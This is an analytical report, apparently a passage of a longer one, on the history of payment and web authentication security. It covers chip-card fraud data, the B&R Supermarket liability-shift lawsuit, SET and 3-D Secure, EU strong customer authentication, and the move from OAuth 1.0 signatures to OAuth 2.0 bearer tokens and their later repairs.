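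On debit cards, the PIN also affected which network carried the payment. Signature debit ran on the same Visa, Mastercard and Discover systems as credit cards, while PIN debit grew out of domestic cash machine networks such as STAR and NYCE. The Durbin Amendment, part of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, capped debit interchange and gave merchants a choice of network, and the Federal Reserve's rules required every debit card to work on at least two unaffiliated networks. Merchants can therefore send a payment over the cheaper one. Entering a PIN made a payment suitable for a domestic network, so Visa or Mastercard could lose business each time a customer did so.

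The move to chip cards put the choice of debit networks at risk for a while. Visa and Mastercard held intellectual property that chip debit cards depended on, and could have shared it only with each other or with domestic networks they selected. After a long dispute, they began licensing the necessary technology to the domestic networks for free in February 2014.

In 2018 the card networks dropped the signature requirement as well. EMV had always allowed payments with no check on the cardholder, and these became normal for credit cards in American shops without requiring a change to the specification. The chip still provides holder binding and transaction binding, but user verification has disappeared.

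### What happened to fraud

Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Kansas City Fed, compared the two kinds of debit network in a February 2025 study. Dual-message networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, send one message to authorize a payment and another to settle it, and traditionally used signatures. Single-message networks, such as STAR, use one message for both and traditionally use PINs. Hayashi took fraud figures from the Federal Reserve Board's reports for 2011 to 2021, excluding prepaid cards, and divided the value of each kind of fraud by the value of payments made in person.

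| Fraud on debit cards used in person, in basis points | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit, dual-message | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Counterfeit, single-message | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Lost or stolen, dual-message | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Lost or stolen, single-message | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Chip payments rose from under 5% of in-person payments on these debit cards in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. Counterfeit fraud on dual-message networks nevertheless returned to its starting level after falling to 6.6 basis points in 2017. In Australia and France, counterfeit fraud was around 0.1 basis points in 2021. Total in-person fraud on dual-message networks rose from 10.1 basis points in 2017 to 14.9 in 2021, while on single-message networks it fell from 6.5 to 3.7.

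Hayashi suspects that part of the counterfeit problem came from the magnetic stripe, which American cards kept, as British ones had. Criminals copy the stripe with a device hidden in a cash machine or fuel pump, then put the data on a card with a deliberately damaged chip. When they insert the card, the terminal cannot read the chip and may read the stripe instead. The evidence is incomplete because the sharp rise in card copying that Hayashi cites dates from 2022 and 2023, after the fraud data end.

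The liability shift moved costs as intended. Issuers' losses on dual-message networks fell as a share of spending in the first two years after the shift and again between 2019 and 2021, although total fraud was higher in 2021. That year merchants lost 7.9 basis points, issuers 4.3 and cardholders 2.5. On single-message networks, merchants' losses jumped after 2015, then fell from 2017 along with fraud, and issuers still bore more of the losses than merchants.

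The rise in cardholders' losses is harder to explain, because neither the networks' rules nor federal regulation changed between 2011 and 2021. Federal rules cap a debit customer's loss at $50 if she reports a missing card within two business days of learning of it, and at $500 if she reports it later. If she does not report an unauthorized payment within 60 days of receiving the statement that lists it, her liability for later ones may be unlimited. Hayashi guessed that customers had become slower to report or that issuers had become stricter about refunds. In Britain, banks could point to a correct PIN when they refused a refund, but American cardholders' losses rose most on the networks that traditionally asked for a signature.

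These data can't show how much a PIN would have saved. Single-message and dual-message networks already differed before the chip arrived, and they may carry different kinds of purchase. Some single-message networks also now allow small payments without a PIN, so the comparison doesn't isolate the PIN's effect. The figures cover only issuers subject to the federal fee cap, whose cards account for more than two-thirds of debit spending by value. Hayashi had to estimate how that spending divided between shops and remote purchases, and counted all lost-or-stolen fraud as in-person fraud. If some of that fraud happened online, and that part grew, the tripling on dual-message networks is overstated.

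The data gap is bigger for credit cards, because 2016 is the last year for which the Federal Reserve estimated their in-person fraud rates separately. Still, the debit figures rule out the simple claim that high chip adoption brought American fraud down to the levels of countries that used chips with PINs.

### Who decides at EMVCo

Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover, Japan's JCB and China's UnionPay own EMVCo in equal shares. Banks, merchants and processors can take part as associates, who advise the owners. In 2016 Senator Dick Durbin, after whom the debit amendment is named, wrote to EMVCo to ask about its governance and its effect on competition, and urged it to give outsiders a meaningful vote on standards. EMVCo replied that it writes specifications for security and interoperability but does not set the rules for using them. It said the individual networks were responsible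 for the liability shift.

That reply is accurate but incomplete. EMV permits a PIN and does not specify who pays for fraud, but four of EMVCo's six owners made the liability rule, and merchants had no vote in EMVCo or in those four card networks.

Merchants did have a place in the EMV Migration Forum, an industry group formed in 2012 to coordinate the American move to chip cards, and could stand for election to its steering committee. Only the global card networks had reserved seats on the committee, according to an earlier Kansas City Fed briefing on the lawsuits that followed the migration. Visa and Mastercard also ran a Payment Security Taskforce. Merchants who later sued said that the two networks had set its objectives and refused to admit Walmart. Discover replied that one or more merchants had taken part.

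Walmart and Kroger each sued Visa, and Home Depot sued Visa and Mastercard. The merchants alleged that the networks had stopped them from promoting chip-and-PIN, denying them the choice of debit network that the Durbin Amendment gave them. Visa later revised its debit routing rules.

The Kansas City Fed briefing found some merit in the networks' position. If each of the four networks had set its own deadline, merchants and shoppers would have been confused, and networks may stop attempting security upgrades if every joint effort ends in a lawsuit. The briefing also suggested that a wider range of members in joint bodies could prevent the appearance of collusion.

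### The B and R Supermarket case

On March 8, 2016, two Florida retailers, B & R Supermarket (trading as Milam's Market) and Grove Liquors, sued the four networks, EMVCo and several large banks. The retailers received 220 chargebacks in the nine months after the liability shift and blamed the shift for 212 of them, according to Digital Transactions' *Another Merchant Lawsuit Settlement Is Reached, This One on EMV-Related Chargebacks*. They alleged that the networks had conspired to adopt nearly identical rules on the same date. They also complained that merchants still paid for fraud protection through interchange but no longer received it, according to ATM Marketplace's *Court allows merchants to proceed with EMV case against card networks* (2016).

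The timing removed a form of competition. If one network had kept the old rule for another year, shops without chip terminals would have had a reason to steer customers towards its cards. Judge William Alsup, who first heard the case in California, thought Discover in particular had passed up an obvious chance to win business, and called its choice "suggestive of collusion", as Courthouse News reported. In September 2016 he let the claims against the networks proceed and dismissed those against the banks and EMVCo for lack of specific allegations.

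Companies can also arrive at the same date without agreeing on it. Discover said that, as the smallest network, it risked being left out of the transition if its timetable differed from the others'. American Express said it had followed Visa and Mastercard to avoid attracting fraud, and put its own date at October 16. The defendants also said that a large theft of card data from the retailer Target, announced in December 2013, had led officials to press for a faster change. American antitrust law does not forbid companies from copying one another, so the merchants had to show that the networks had acted together.

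The case moved to New York in 2017. In September 2024, Judge Margo Brodie denied the networks' request to end it without a trial. Brodie found no direct evidence of an agreement, but enough circumstantial evidence for a jury to consider: a common motive, conduct that went against each network's own interest, and frequent contact between them. Brodie later refused to reconsider the decision as to Discover. That ruling, *B & R Supermarket, Inc. v. Visa Inc*, describes an internal Discover presentation from August 2013 that raised the possibility of negotiating with Visa and Mastercard over later dates and advised against announcing a new date "until all brands agree". Discover answered that the presentation concerned only debit cards, that its author had no power to decide, and that it had recommended waiting to see what happened.

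The four card networks settled for a total of $231.7 million, so no jury weighed these accounts. Discover agreed to pay $12.2 million and American Express $20 million. In October 2025, after a fifth round of mediation, Visa settled for $119.7 million and Mastercard for $79.8 million, according to the Nilson Report's *Merchants Settle with Visa and Mastercard* (2025). All four denied wrongdoing, and the court never decided whether they had broken the law.

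Robbins LLP's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval of Settlement* (2025), written by the merchants' lawyers for the earlier settlements, gives both sides' estimates of the damages. The merchants' expert assumed that, without collusion, the networks would have delayed the shift by two years, and estimated damages of $1.45 billion. Estimates by Visa's experts ranged from $24.6 million to $1.42 billion, depending on the length of the delay and the payments included. The settlements total about 16% of the merchants' estimate.

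Judge Brian Cogan gave the settlements final approval in April 2026, according to Robbins LLP's *Credit Card Chip Settlement*. They cover about 400,000 merchants that paid such chargebacks between October 2015 and September 2017. The lawyers had said they would seek about $66 million in fees and up to $5 million in expenses. If they received the full amount, the average merchant's share would be about $400 before administrative costs. American Banker's *Visa, Mastercard settle merchant suit for nearly $200M* noted that the settlements left the liability shift in force, so a shop that reads only the stripe still pays for fraud committed with counterfeit copies of chip cards.

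## Card payments online: SET and 3-D Secure, 1996 to 2026

The chip in Maria's card doesn't protect her when she buys shoes from a website, because no terminal reads it. She types the card number, the expiry date and the three-digit code on the back, and anyone who has copied those details can type them too. The industry calls this a card-not-present payment. Visa and Mastercard developed a much more secure design for these payments in 1996, but few shops or shoppers adopted it.

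### SET and its dual signature

The design was Secure Electronic Transaction, or SET, which Microsoft, Netscape and IBM also backed. *Does the Online Card Payment System Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?* (Ali, 2018), a doctoral thesis, describes how it worked. Each shopper installed a wallet program that stored her encrypted card details and signed messages with a private key. A certificate, a signed statement from a trusted authority, linked that key to her. The shop and the payment gateway, a server run by the acquirer or its contractor, also had certificates.

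When Maria paid, her wallet created two messages. The order listed the shoes and the price, and the payment instruction gave the card number and the amount. The wallet encrypted the payment instruction so that only the gateway could read it, then sent both messages to the shop. The shop read the order and forwarded the payment instruction to the gateway. This kept the card number from the shop and the details of the purchase from the bank.

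Separating the messages creates a new risk, because a dishonest shop could attach Maria's payment to some other order. The dual signature prevented this. The wallet computed a hash of each message, which is a short fingerprint that in practice no other message shares. It then joined the two hashes, hashed the result and signed it with Maria's key:

dual signature = Sign(H(H(order) ‖ H(payment)))

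The shop received the order, the hash of the payment instruction and the signature. The gateway received the payment instruction, the hash of the order and the same signature. Each could confirm that Maria had signed this order together with this payment, although each could read only one of them. If the shop later claimed that she had ordered boots, the hash of that order would not match and the signature check would fail.

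SET therefore offered holder binding, transaction binding and evidence that an outsider could check. It did not guarantee informed consent, because malicious software on Maria's computer could show her one order while the wallet signed another.

### Why plain card numbers won

Shops instead used SSL, the forerunner of today's TLS, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. It protects the card number on its way to the shop and helps the browser confirm that the shop is genuine. But the shop still receives the number and may store it, and SSL doesn't verify that the person typing is the cardholder.

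SET needed wallets and certificates for shoppers, new server software for shops, and gateways for acquirers, and each was useless until the others were in place. SSL needed none of this. As Anderson and colleagues explain, mail-order firms had long treated the card number as a username and the expiry date as a password. New websites could put their payments through the same system on the same terms, so a shop could start selling without waiting for anyone.

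The fraud rules probably didn't help SET either. SET needed shoppers to install wallets and issuers to support them, but merchants generally paid for card-not-present fraud, so shoppers and issuers stood to save little.

### Fraud moves online and 3-D Secure spreads

Chip cards made fraud in shops harder, so more criminals exploited this weakness. Murdoch and Anderson's *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode* (2010) reports that British card-not-present fraud rose 118% between 2003 and 2008, to £328.4 million, more than half of all card fraud. By 2016 it was £432.3 million, or 70% of the total. Online spending was also growing, so not all of the increase came from criminals moving away from shops.

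Visa had introduced 3-D Secure in 2001, and the rise in fraud gave banks a reason to promote it. The three domains in the name are the bank, the merchant and the payment network.

1. Maria submits her card number at the checkout. Software on the shop's site asks a directory run by the card network whether her issuer takes part.
2. The issuer's authentication server replies that it can check this card.
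3. The shop sends Maria's browser to that server with a request describing the purchase.
4. The server displays a form, and Maria types a password that she has registered with the issuer.
5. If the password is right, the server returns a cryptographic result code to the shop through her browser.
6. The shop adds the code to its normal authorization request. The issuer compares the code with its own copy, checks her funds, and approves or refuses the payment.

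When a shop went through these steps, the issuer generally paid for fraud on the purchase instead of the shop. Visa told merchants that the system addressed 73% of their chargebacks. By 2010 the Visa version alone had 250 million users, and Murdoch and Anderson thought the system was probably the largest of its kind ever deployed. Better-engineered login systems such as OpenID and InfoCard had failed to spread, they argued, because there was no agreement on who would pay when something went wrong.

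### What customers lost

Murdoch and Anderson considered the engineering of 3-D Secure terrible. The specification covered the messages between the companies but let each issuer decide how to verify the customer, and some issuers chose poor methods.

The password form appeared in a pop-up window or, later, in a frame inside the shop's page. Neither had an address bar, though banks had spent years telling customers to check a site's address before entering a password. When one of the two researchers first saw the form, he traced it to an unfamiliar address and called his bank, which told him it was a phishing site. The address actually belonged to Cyota, a contractor that ran the check for many British banks.

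Enrolment was also insecure. To save money, most banks had customers choose a password during their first purchase at a participating shop instead of mailing one to their registered address. Some banks confirmed the customer's identity by asking for a date of birth, and others asked for nothing. Criminals copied the enrolment form to collect banking details. In several cases a date of birth was also enough to reset the password, and one bank invited anyone who entered the wrong password twice to set a new one. Another bank asked for the customer's cash machine PIN.

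A customer who set a password also accepted new contract terms while she was trying to buy something. The Royal Bank of Scotland's terms made her "financially responsible for all uses of RBS Secure". As with the PIN, she lost the legal protection that British customers had against forged signatures. Refusing was difficult. Visa required banks to let customers decline at least three times, but NatWest would not let one of the researchers buy anything with a Maestro card until he enrolled. The network's rules moved the cost of fraud from the shop to the issuer, and the issuer's terms could then move it to the customer.

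The system also lost SET's privacy protections. The issuer had to receive a description of the purchase in order to show it to Maria, and contractors such as Cyota saw purchase details from many banks.

Murdoch and Anderson proposed that the bank show the customer the amount and the payee and ask for a code to approve that payment. Banks could send the code by text message as a stopgap, and later issue a device with a trustworthy display. They argued that regulators should let banks shift liability to customers only once customers had such a device. Murdoch worked part-time for Cronto, which sold one of the stopgaps they suggested, though their argument doesn't depend on that product.

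### Shops that preferred the fraud

Many shops disliked 3-D Secure because customers abandoned purchases at the login screen. Ali cites figures of up to 43% of American and 55% of Chinese customers, though some of them may have been thieves without the password. The consultancy cxpartners also reported, in *Verified by Visa and Mastercard SecureCode are broken*, that its clients' sites had converted fewer visitors into buyers.

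Even a small loss of customers can outweigh the savings. In 2021 American merchants lost 13.4 basis points to card-not-present fraud on debit cards that ran over Visa, Mastercard and Discover, according to Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*. Suppose, with an invented margin, that a shop earns 20 cents on each dollar of sales and that 3-D Secure would relieve it of all its fraud losses. The shop gains only if it loses less than

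0.134% ÷ 20% = 0.67%

of its sales. A rate of abandonment anywhere near those reported would make 3-D Secure a bad bargain for most shops, whatever it did for the cardholder. The arithmetic is the same as the one that made American issuers wary of the PIN.

Ali surveyed 389 of the most popular shopping sites and found that only 47 used 3-D Secure. Of the others, 291 asked for the card number, expiry date and three-digit code, and 26 asked for only the card number and expiry date. A shop that did not use 3-D Secure also put people who had never shopped there at risk, because a program could use the site to guess their card details. Most sites allowed between six and ten wrong entries and told the visitor whether the payment had gone through. The program can first find the expiry date at the sites that do not ask for the code. The code has 1,000 possible values, so a program that tries ten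 at each site needs at most 100 sites to find it.

Ali's team tried this guessing attack on their own cards. It worked on Visa cards, but Mastercard's network detected it after fewer than ten attempts, even when they were spread across different shops. 3-D Secure also stops the attack, because the issuer sees every attempt on a card. But a thief can still guess at shops that don't use 3-D Secure, as long as there are enough of them. The team warned 36 sites, and four weeks later 28 of them had changed nothing.

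### 3-D Secure 2 and frictionless approval

EMVCo developed a second version in 2016 to reduce both the lost sales and the fraud. When Maria clicks to pay, her browser now connects in the background to the issuer's server, which sends it a script that collects data about her device. Separately, the shop sends the issuer a request with the card number, the purchase details and her browser's settings. If the issuer judges the risk of fraud to be low, it tells the shop that authentication has succeeded, and Maria does nothing more. This is called frictionless approval.

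If the risk looks higher, the issuer presents a challenge within the shop's page or app. Maria enters a one-time code that the issuer sends to her phone, or uses a fingerprint. The issuer reports the result to the shop's server with a cryptographic code, and the payment proceeds as before.

3-D Secure 2 removed the fixed password, which criminals could steal and customers forgot, and it worked inside phone apps, which the old version did not support. According to the payment networks, more than 80% of approvals are frictionless, meaning the customer takes no extra step. A one-time code is harder to abuse than a password, though a fake site can still ask the customer for the code and use it immediately.

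EMVCo's specification let each issuer decide what to collect from the device and how. To see what they collected, Ali routed his browser's traffic through a program that recorded it and could alter it, then made purchases with three Visa and two Mastercard cards. The issuers' scripts gathered the browser version, plug-ins, language, time zone and screen size, among other things. Their servers also left cookies in the browser that lasted three years, to recognise the machine next time. Some issuers already gave frictionless approvals through the older 3-D Secure messages. That fits a note cxpartners added in May 2012 that the system did not seem to ask every shopper for a password.

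An attacker who obtains this data can try to imitate the cardholder's machine, and Ali demonstrated such an attack. The danger depends on how heavily issuers weigh the data, which Ali, Groß and van Moorsel (2018) tested in *Investigation of 3-D Secure's Model for Fraud Detection* with four British cards at two British shops. They varied the device data, the price ($13 or $406) and the country they ordered from (Britain or Germany).

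A change in any one of these raised the odds of a challenge roughly five- to sevenfold. But the estimated chance of a challenge was only 60% even for an order from Germany with a second factor changed. Issuers refused payments more readily than they challenged them. The chance of refusal was below 5% for an ordinary purchase from Britain and about 40% after one change. It was about 60% for a purchase from Germany, and a further change made refusal nearly certain. The experiment involved at most 100 payments on cards belonging to one person, so the exact figures are uncertain.

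Frictionless approval gave up user verification and informed consent for most of the payments it covered. The issuer knows that the order came from a familiar computer, but Maria's teenage son would pass the same check if he used that computer. Only the shop showed her the amount. In a dispute, the issuer has browser settings, cookies and its own risk estimate, but no record of anything Maria did. The lack of a record may help her, since a bank cannot easily accuse her of carelessness with a password she never typed, but it leaves an outsider with little evidence of who approved the purchase.

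### The European rule and its exemptions

In 2015 the European Union passed its revised Payment Services Directive, which required strong customer authentication. The customer must supply two of three things: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; or something she is, such as a fingerprint. For a remote payment, the resulting code must also be specific to the amount and the payee, which is called transaction binding. Murdoch and Anderson had asked for something close to this in 2010.

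Payment companies objected. Ali reports that they wanted issuers to be free to skip the check when they judged the risk to be low. The final rules kept the requirement but added exemptions. One lets issuers and acquirers with low fraud rates skip strong authentication on remote payments of up to €500 that look safe. Others cover small purchases, recurring payments and payees on the customer's trusted list. The rule does not apply to payments by mail or telephone, or to payments that a merchant initiates later under an arrangement the customer approved once with strong authentication. In Europe, frictionless approval is therefore lawful only where one of these exceptions applies, and a payment company that uses an exemption takes on the liability for unauthorised payments.

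Strong authentication covered 64% of the value of electronic card payments in 2024 but only 40% of their number, mainly because shoppers tap their cards for small purchases. These figures, from the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), are for cards issued in the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries).

Remote payments made up 28% of card spending and 83% of card fraud by value. Their fraud rate was 9.1 basis points, compared with 0.7 for payments in person. The table gives fraud rates for remote card payments without strong authentication in the second half of 2024.

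| Reason for not using strong authentication | Fraud, in basis points |
|---|---|
| Other, such as payments reported as outside the rule | 16 |
| Recurring payment | 13 |
| Payment initiated by the merchant | 12 |
| Low value | 11 |
| Judged to be low risk | 8 |
| Trusted payee | 2 |
| Secure corporate system | 2 |

The payments that had passed as low risk had almost the same fraud rate as remote payments in general, which suggests that the risk analysis did not work well. The first row is more troubling because it shows that companies reported 26% of the remote card payments made without strong authentication in 2024 as outside the rule's scope. The EBA and ECB considered that share high given their earlier guidance that ordinary card payments are within scope, and they called for further investigation into whether companies were applying the rule correctly. If they were not, some payments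 are not getting the protection the law requires.

### How much did strong authentication help?

Within the EEA, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it in 2024. Companies are supposed to exempt their safer payments from authentication, so the true benefit could be larger. But the comparison combines shop and online purchases, which carry very different risks, so it doesn't isolate how much strong authentication reduces fraud online.

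The fraud rate was about 17 times higher when the payee's bank was outside the EEA, where the strong authentication rule may not apply, than for domestic payments. Distance and weaker cooperation between banks probably account for some of this gap, since cross-border payments inside the EEA also had more fraud than domestic ones, and fraud outside the EEA was high even on payments with strong authentication. Still, payments outside the EEA without strong authentication had three times the fraud rate by value of those with it.

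Criminals have also adapted by targeting exempt payments or tricking customers into authenticating a payment themselves, according to EBA (2025), the authority's press release on the figures. The second method is still uncommon with cards, at about 9% of remote card fraud by value in 2024, but it accounted for 74% of fraud on credit transfers, where money goes straight from one bank account to another. The code can confirm that a customer approved sending €2,000 to a certain account, but not that she knew the account belonged to a fraudster.

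Customers bore about 85% of the losses on credit transfers, and the EBA and ECB suggest that banks may be treating every authenticated payment as an authorised one. For cards, customers bore 38% of losses overall, but their share ranged from 12% in some countries to more than 87% in others, although the same directive applied. One cause may be that countries interpret "authorisation" and "gross negligence" differently.

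### The United States without a mandate

Card-not-present fraud rates jumped in many countries after they adopted chips, but not in the United States. Hayashi calculated the rates for debit cards, using the same Federal Reserve reports as in her study of fraud in shops. On the networks that traditionally used signatures, the rate rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015, before chips could have had much effect. It rose by less than 2 basis points over the next two years and by slightly more than 2 from 2017 to 2019.

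Hayashi gives two possible reasons. American criminals had less need to move online, because they could still use copied stripes and stolen cards in shops. American companies also already had better tools against online fraud than European companies had when they introduced chips in the early 2000s. Both could be true, and the data can't separate their effects. In Australia and France, the rate has been falling since the mid-2010s as companies adopted strong authentication and other measures, but it stayed above 20 basis points until 2019 in Australia and 2020 in France.

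American merchants made little use of 3-D Secure, so they bore most of the fraud losses. On the same networks, merchants' losses rose from 10.0 basis points in 2011 to 15.0 in 2019, while issuers' stayed around 4. Cardholders' losses were smaller but rose from 0.4 to 1.8. A survey by the debit network Pulse suggests that total fraud rose from 26.1 basis points in 2019 to 41.6 in 2023, though it gives small issuers as much weight as large ones.

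EMVCo is revising 3-D Secure again. Tabitha Odom, who chairs its board of managers, listed a simpler structure for the specifications and changes to support purchases by AI agents among its priorities for 2026. The current design suits agents poorly because an agent that shops from a data centre doesn't have the familiar browser that frictionless approval relies on, and a challenge still needs an answer from the cardholder.

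## OAuth, 2007 to 2026: from signed requests to bearer tokens

An online shop that stores Maria's card number can misuse or lose it, and in the mid-2000s many websites created the same risk with passwords. A site that offered to print her photos or find her friends asked for the password to her photo or email account, logged in as her and copied what it needed. To shut the site out, she had to change the password, which also cut off every other service she had given it to.

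A small group of web developers wrote OAuth to end this practice. They settled version 1.0 in October 2007 and revised it in June 2009 to close a security hole. Hammer-Lahav (2010) published the revised version as *The OAuth 1.0 Protocol* through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

### One signed request

In Hammer-Lahav's example, a printing site needs a private photo from a photo-sharing site. The printing site has already registered with the photo site and holds an identifier and a shared secret. When Maria orders a print, the printing site sends her browser to the photo site, where she signs in and approves the request. The photo site then gives the printing site a token representing her permission and a second secret tied to that token.

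To fetch the photo, the printing site sends a request with a signature:

signature = HMAC(both secrets, method ‖ address ‖ parameters)

HMAC produces a message authentication code, as a chip card does for a payment. The method is the type of request, in this case to read a file. The parameters include the file name, the token, the time and a nonce, a random string that the printing site uses only once. The printing site does not send either secret in the request. The photo site has copies of both, so it can recompute the signature and check that it matches the one it received.

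If a thief copies this request in transit, resending it fails because the photo site has already accepted that nonce. Changing vacation.jpg to passport.jpg also fails because the signature no longer matches. The signature therefore provides holder binding and a good deal of transaction binding.

The signature doesn't cover the body of most requests, so a thief could alter data that the app uploads. Someone who breaks into the printing site can take both secrets and sign any request with them. Signing was also optional from the start. OAuth 1.0 allowed a method called PLAINTEXT, in which the app sends both secrets over an encrypted connection, and Hammer-Lahav left the choice of method to each service.

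### The case against signatures

Signing works only if the app and the server build the same text to sign. The app has to encode each parameter, sort and join them, then encode the result again. In one of Hammer-Lahav's examples, an equals sign inside a value ends up as %253D. If the two versions differ by a single character, the server rejects the request and need not explain why. Critics argued that this took developers too much time, and that any serious site needed TLS anyway, which hides requests from eavesdroppers.

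Hardt, Tom and two colleagues, who worked for Microsoft, Yahoo and Google, proposed a simpler design known as WRAP in *OAuth Web Resource Authorization Profiles* (2010). An app sends a short-lived bearer token with each request instead of signing it, and uses a longer-lived refresh token to get new bearer tokens.

WRAP also suited companies with many servers. Under OAuth 1.0, a server that received a request needed the app's secrets and a record of recent nonces. Under WRAP, one authorization server could issue and sign the tokens, and every other server could check the signature on its own. WRAP was simpler for small developers, but they had to obtain TLS certificates.

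The IETF replaced Hardt and colleagues' draft with one from its own OAuth working group. The OAuth wiki's *OAuth WRAP* describes WRAP as the basis for OAuth 2.0. By June 2010 the new draft, *The OAuth 2.0 Protocol* (Hammer-Lahav, Recordon and Hardt, 2010), had editors from Yahoo, Facebook and Microsoft. The IETF published OAuth 2.0 in October 2012, along with a companion standard for bearer tokens.

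### The authorization-code flow

OAuth 2.0 offers several ways to get a token. Web apps mainly use the authorization-code flow. In the photo example it runs as follows.

1. The printing site registers with the photo service and receives an identifier and a secret. It also registers the web address to which users should return.
2. When Maria orders a print, the site sends her browser to the photo service's authorization server. The request includes the site's identifier, the return address and a scope, which is a list of the permissions it wants.
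3. Maria signs in there and approves.
4. The authorization server sends her browser back to the printing site with an authorization code that soon expires.
5. The printing site sends the code and its own secret directly to the authorization server, which replies with an access token and often a refresh token.
6. The printing site attaches the access token to each request for a photo.

The extra step with the code keeps the token out of Maria's browser, where it could end up in the browsing history or in another site's logs. The printing site proves its identity only in step 5, and in step 6 the photo server accepts the token from anyone who presents it.

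A thief who copies a bearer-token request gets the token and can use it repeatedly, from any computer, until it expires or somebody revokes it. He can list and download all of Maria's photos and, if the scope allows, delete them. A copied OAuth 1.0 request could not be reused even to fetch the same photo. A stolen refresh token can last much longer than an access token, but if the app keeps a secret, the thief needs that too.

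### The editor resigns

Eran Hammer, who had earlier published as Hammer-Lahav, edited OAuth 2.0 for three years and more than two dozen drafts. In July 2012 he announced that he had resigned, left the working group and withdrawn his name from the standard (Hammer, 2012). One of his complaints, quoted in *OAuth 2.0 and the road to hell* (Carvalho, 2012), was that version 2.0 "got rid of all signatures and cryptography at the protocol level" and relied only on TLS. He expected it to be widely adopted for lack of alternatives and to have major security failures within a couple of years, according to Slashdot's *OAuth 2.0 Standard Editor Quits, Takes Name Off Spec*.

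Some developers agreed. Bilbie, who was writing a software library for the new standard, wanted signatures back because anyone who stole an access token could use it freely (*OAuth 2.0 and the road to Hell*, 2012).

Hannes Tschofenig, one of the working group's chairs, gave its side in *Re: Oauth blog post* (2012). He replied that Hammer had stepped down because the group disagreed with some of his design decisions, particularly one about security, and that this happens in other groups too. He added that many of the people attacking the IETF had never taken part. On the standard's difficulty, he argued that web developers should use a ready-made library, as they do for TLS, instead of reading the specification.

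That is sensible advice, but it weakens the case for dropping signatures, since a library could have done the signing as well. James Roper, commenting on a post by Tim Bray, said that in his experience OAuth 1.0 just worked once somebody competent had written the library.

Bray (2012), who worked at Google, defended the new standard in *Oauth2 dead*. He reported that OAuth 2.0 already protected a large share of Google's services, satisfied the company's security staff and was far better than what Google had offered before. He agreed with Hammer that demands from business software vendors had made the work harder. He also doubted that code written for one provider would work with another, though he wasn't sure how much that mattered.

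### An open process and unequal influence

Anyone can join an IETF working group's mailing list and object to a draft, whereas merchants at EMVCo could only advise the owners. But this did not give every IETF participant equal influence. WRAP's designers worked for companies that could deploy it without the group's approval. Following the debate also took time, and Bray thought that only a full-time professional could even understand what the business vendors wanted.

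Roper argued that Google could have invented its own protocol and developers would still have written the missing software, because they wanted access to Google's services. A start-up can't count on developers to do that, so it needs a standard that works without adjustment. A specification with many options is therefore easier for a large platform to use than for a small one, even if both helped to write it.

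Hammer represented Yahoo when he edited the 2010 drafts, so this wasn't simply a contest between large companies and independent developers. The record also doesn't show that small developers as a group wanted signatures, since they were the ones who struggled with them.

Hammer was right about adoption, and the failures began early. Dark Reading's *The Road to Hell Is Authenticated by Facebook* describes how the researcher Egor Homakov combined weaknesses in Facebook's logins with a bug in Chrome, so that he could obtain credentials for any app a user had approved on Facebook. But the largest thefts came more than a decade after Hammer's warning.

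### Repairs, 2015 to 2025

The first major repair protected the authorization code. On a phone, a malicious app can sometimes register the same return address as a genuine one and catch the code meant for it. An app on a phone also can't keep a secret, since anyone can take the app apart, so the secret in step 5 offers no protection. The IETF published PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) in 2015. The app invents a random value, the verifier, and sends only a hash of it at the start:

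challenge = SHA-256(verifier)

When the app redeems the code, it has to send the verifier itself. A thief who has both the code and the challenge cannot derive the verifier from them.

Two later standards bind the token to its holder again. With certificate-bound tokens (2020), the app uses a private key to prove that it owns a certificate each time it connects. The authorization server stores a fingerprint of that certificate with the token, and the server holding the data checks that the fingerprint matches the certificate. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, 2023), the app signs a small statement for each request, containing the request's method and address, the time and a unique identifier.

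An app using DPoP signs nearly the same items that an OAuth 1.0 app signed in 2007. DPoP is easier to implement because the signed statement leaves out the query parameters, so the app doesn't have to sort and encode them. This also means the signature protects less of the request. DPoP uses a key pair, so the server stores no secret that a thief could steal.

In January 2025 the IETF collected the advice in RFC 9700, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues). It bans the method in which an app collects the user's password, which OAuth 2.0 had allowed even though OAuth was created to end that practice. It also requires exact matching of return addresses and advises against sending tokens through the browser. The rules differ for the three repairs above.

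| Repair | Who has to change their software | Status in RFC 9700 |
|---|---|---|
| PKCE | The app and the authorization server | Required for apps that cannot keep a secret, recommended for the rest |
| Certificate-bound tokens | The app, the authorization server and every server that accepts the token | Recommended, by this method or DPoP |
| DPoP | The same | Recommended, by this method or certificates |

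Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that system design or performance may rule out bound tokens in some deployments. They are stricter about refresh tokens for apps that cannot keep a secret. The authorization server must bind these tokens to the app or replace them at every use, so that a copy stops working or its use can be detected. This required fix does not change the servers that hold the data. Under the current best practice, an ordinary access token can still be a bearer token, so holder binding in OAuth 2.0 remains a dropped property by this report's definition.

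The advice in *OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2024) arrived slowly. The working group had planned to submit it by July 2021, according to the IETF's record. Less than a year after it was published, Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues (2025) began an extension, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice*, to cover newly discovered threats.

How widely the rules are followed is harder to establish than the rules themselves. Lodderstedt and colleagues cite research showing that a large portion of apps skip security checks or get them wrong, so they put as much of the work as possible on the servers. They also report that attackers still exploit well-known weaknesses in OAuth software. They give no figure for how many providers bind tokens.

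### What a proof of OAuth covers

In *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* (2016), Fett, Küsters and Schmitz built a mathematical model of browsers, apps and identity providers. While trying to prove that the protocol meets its security goals when everyone follows the recommended practice, they found four attacks.

In the mix-up attack, an attacker deceives a site that offers several login providers about which one the user chose, so the site sends the honest provider's code to a malicious one. A second attack is possible if the authorization server uses redirect code 307 after Maria types her password, because her browser then sends the password on to the app. Fett and colleagues proposed fixes and proved that the repaired protocol was secure in their model. RFC 9700 now requires apps that use more than one provider to defend against mix-up, and forbids the 307 redirect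 after a user enters a password.

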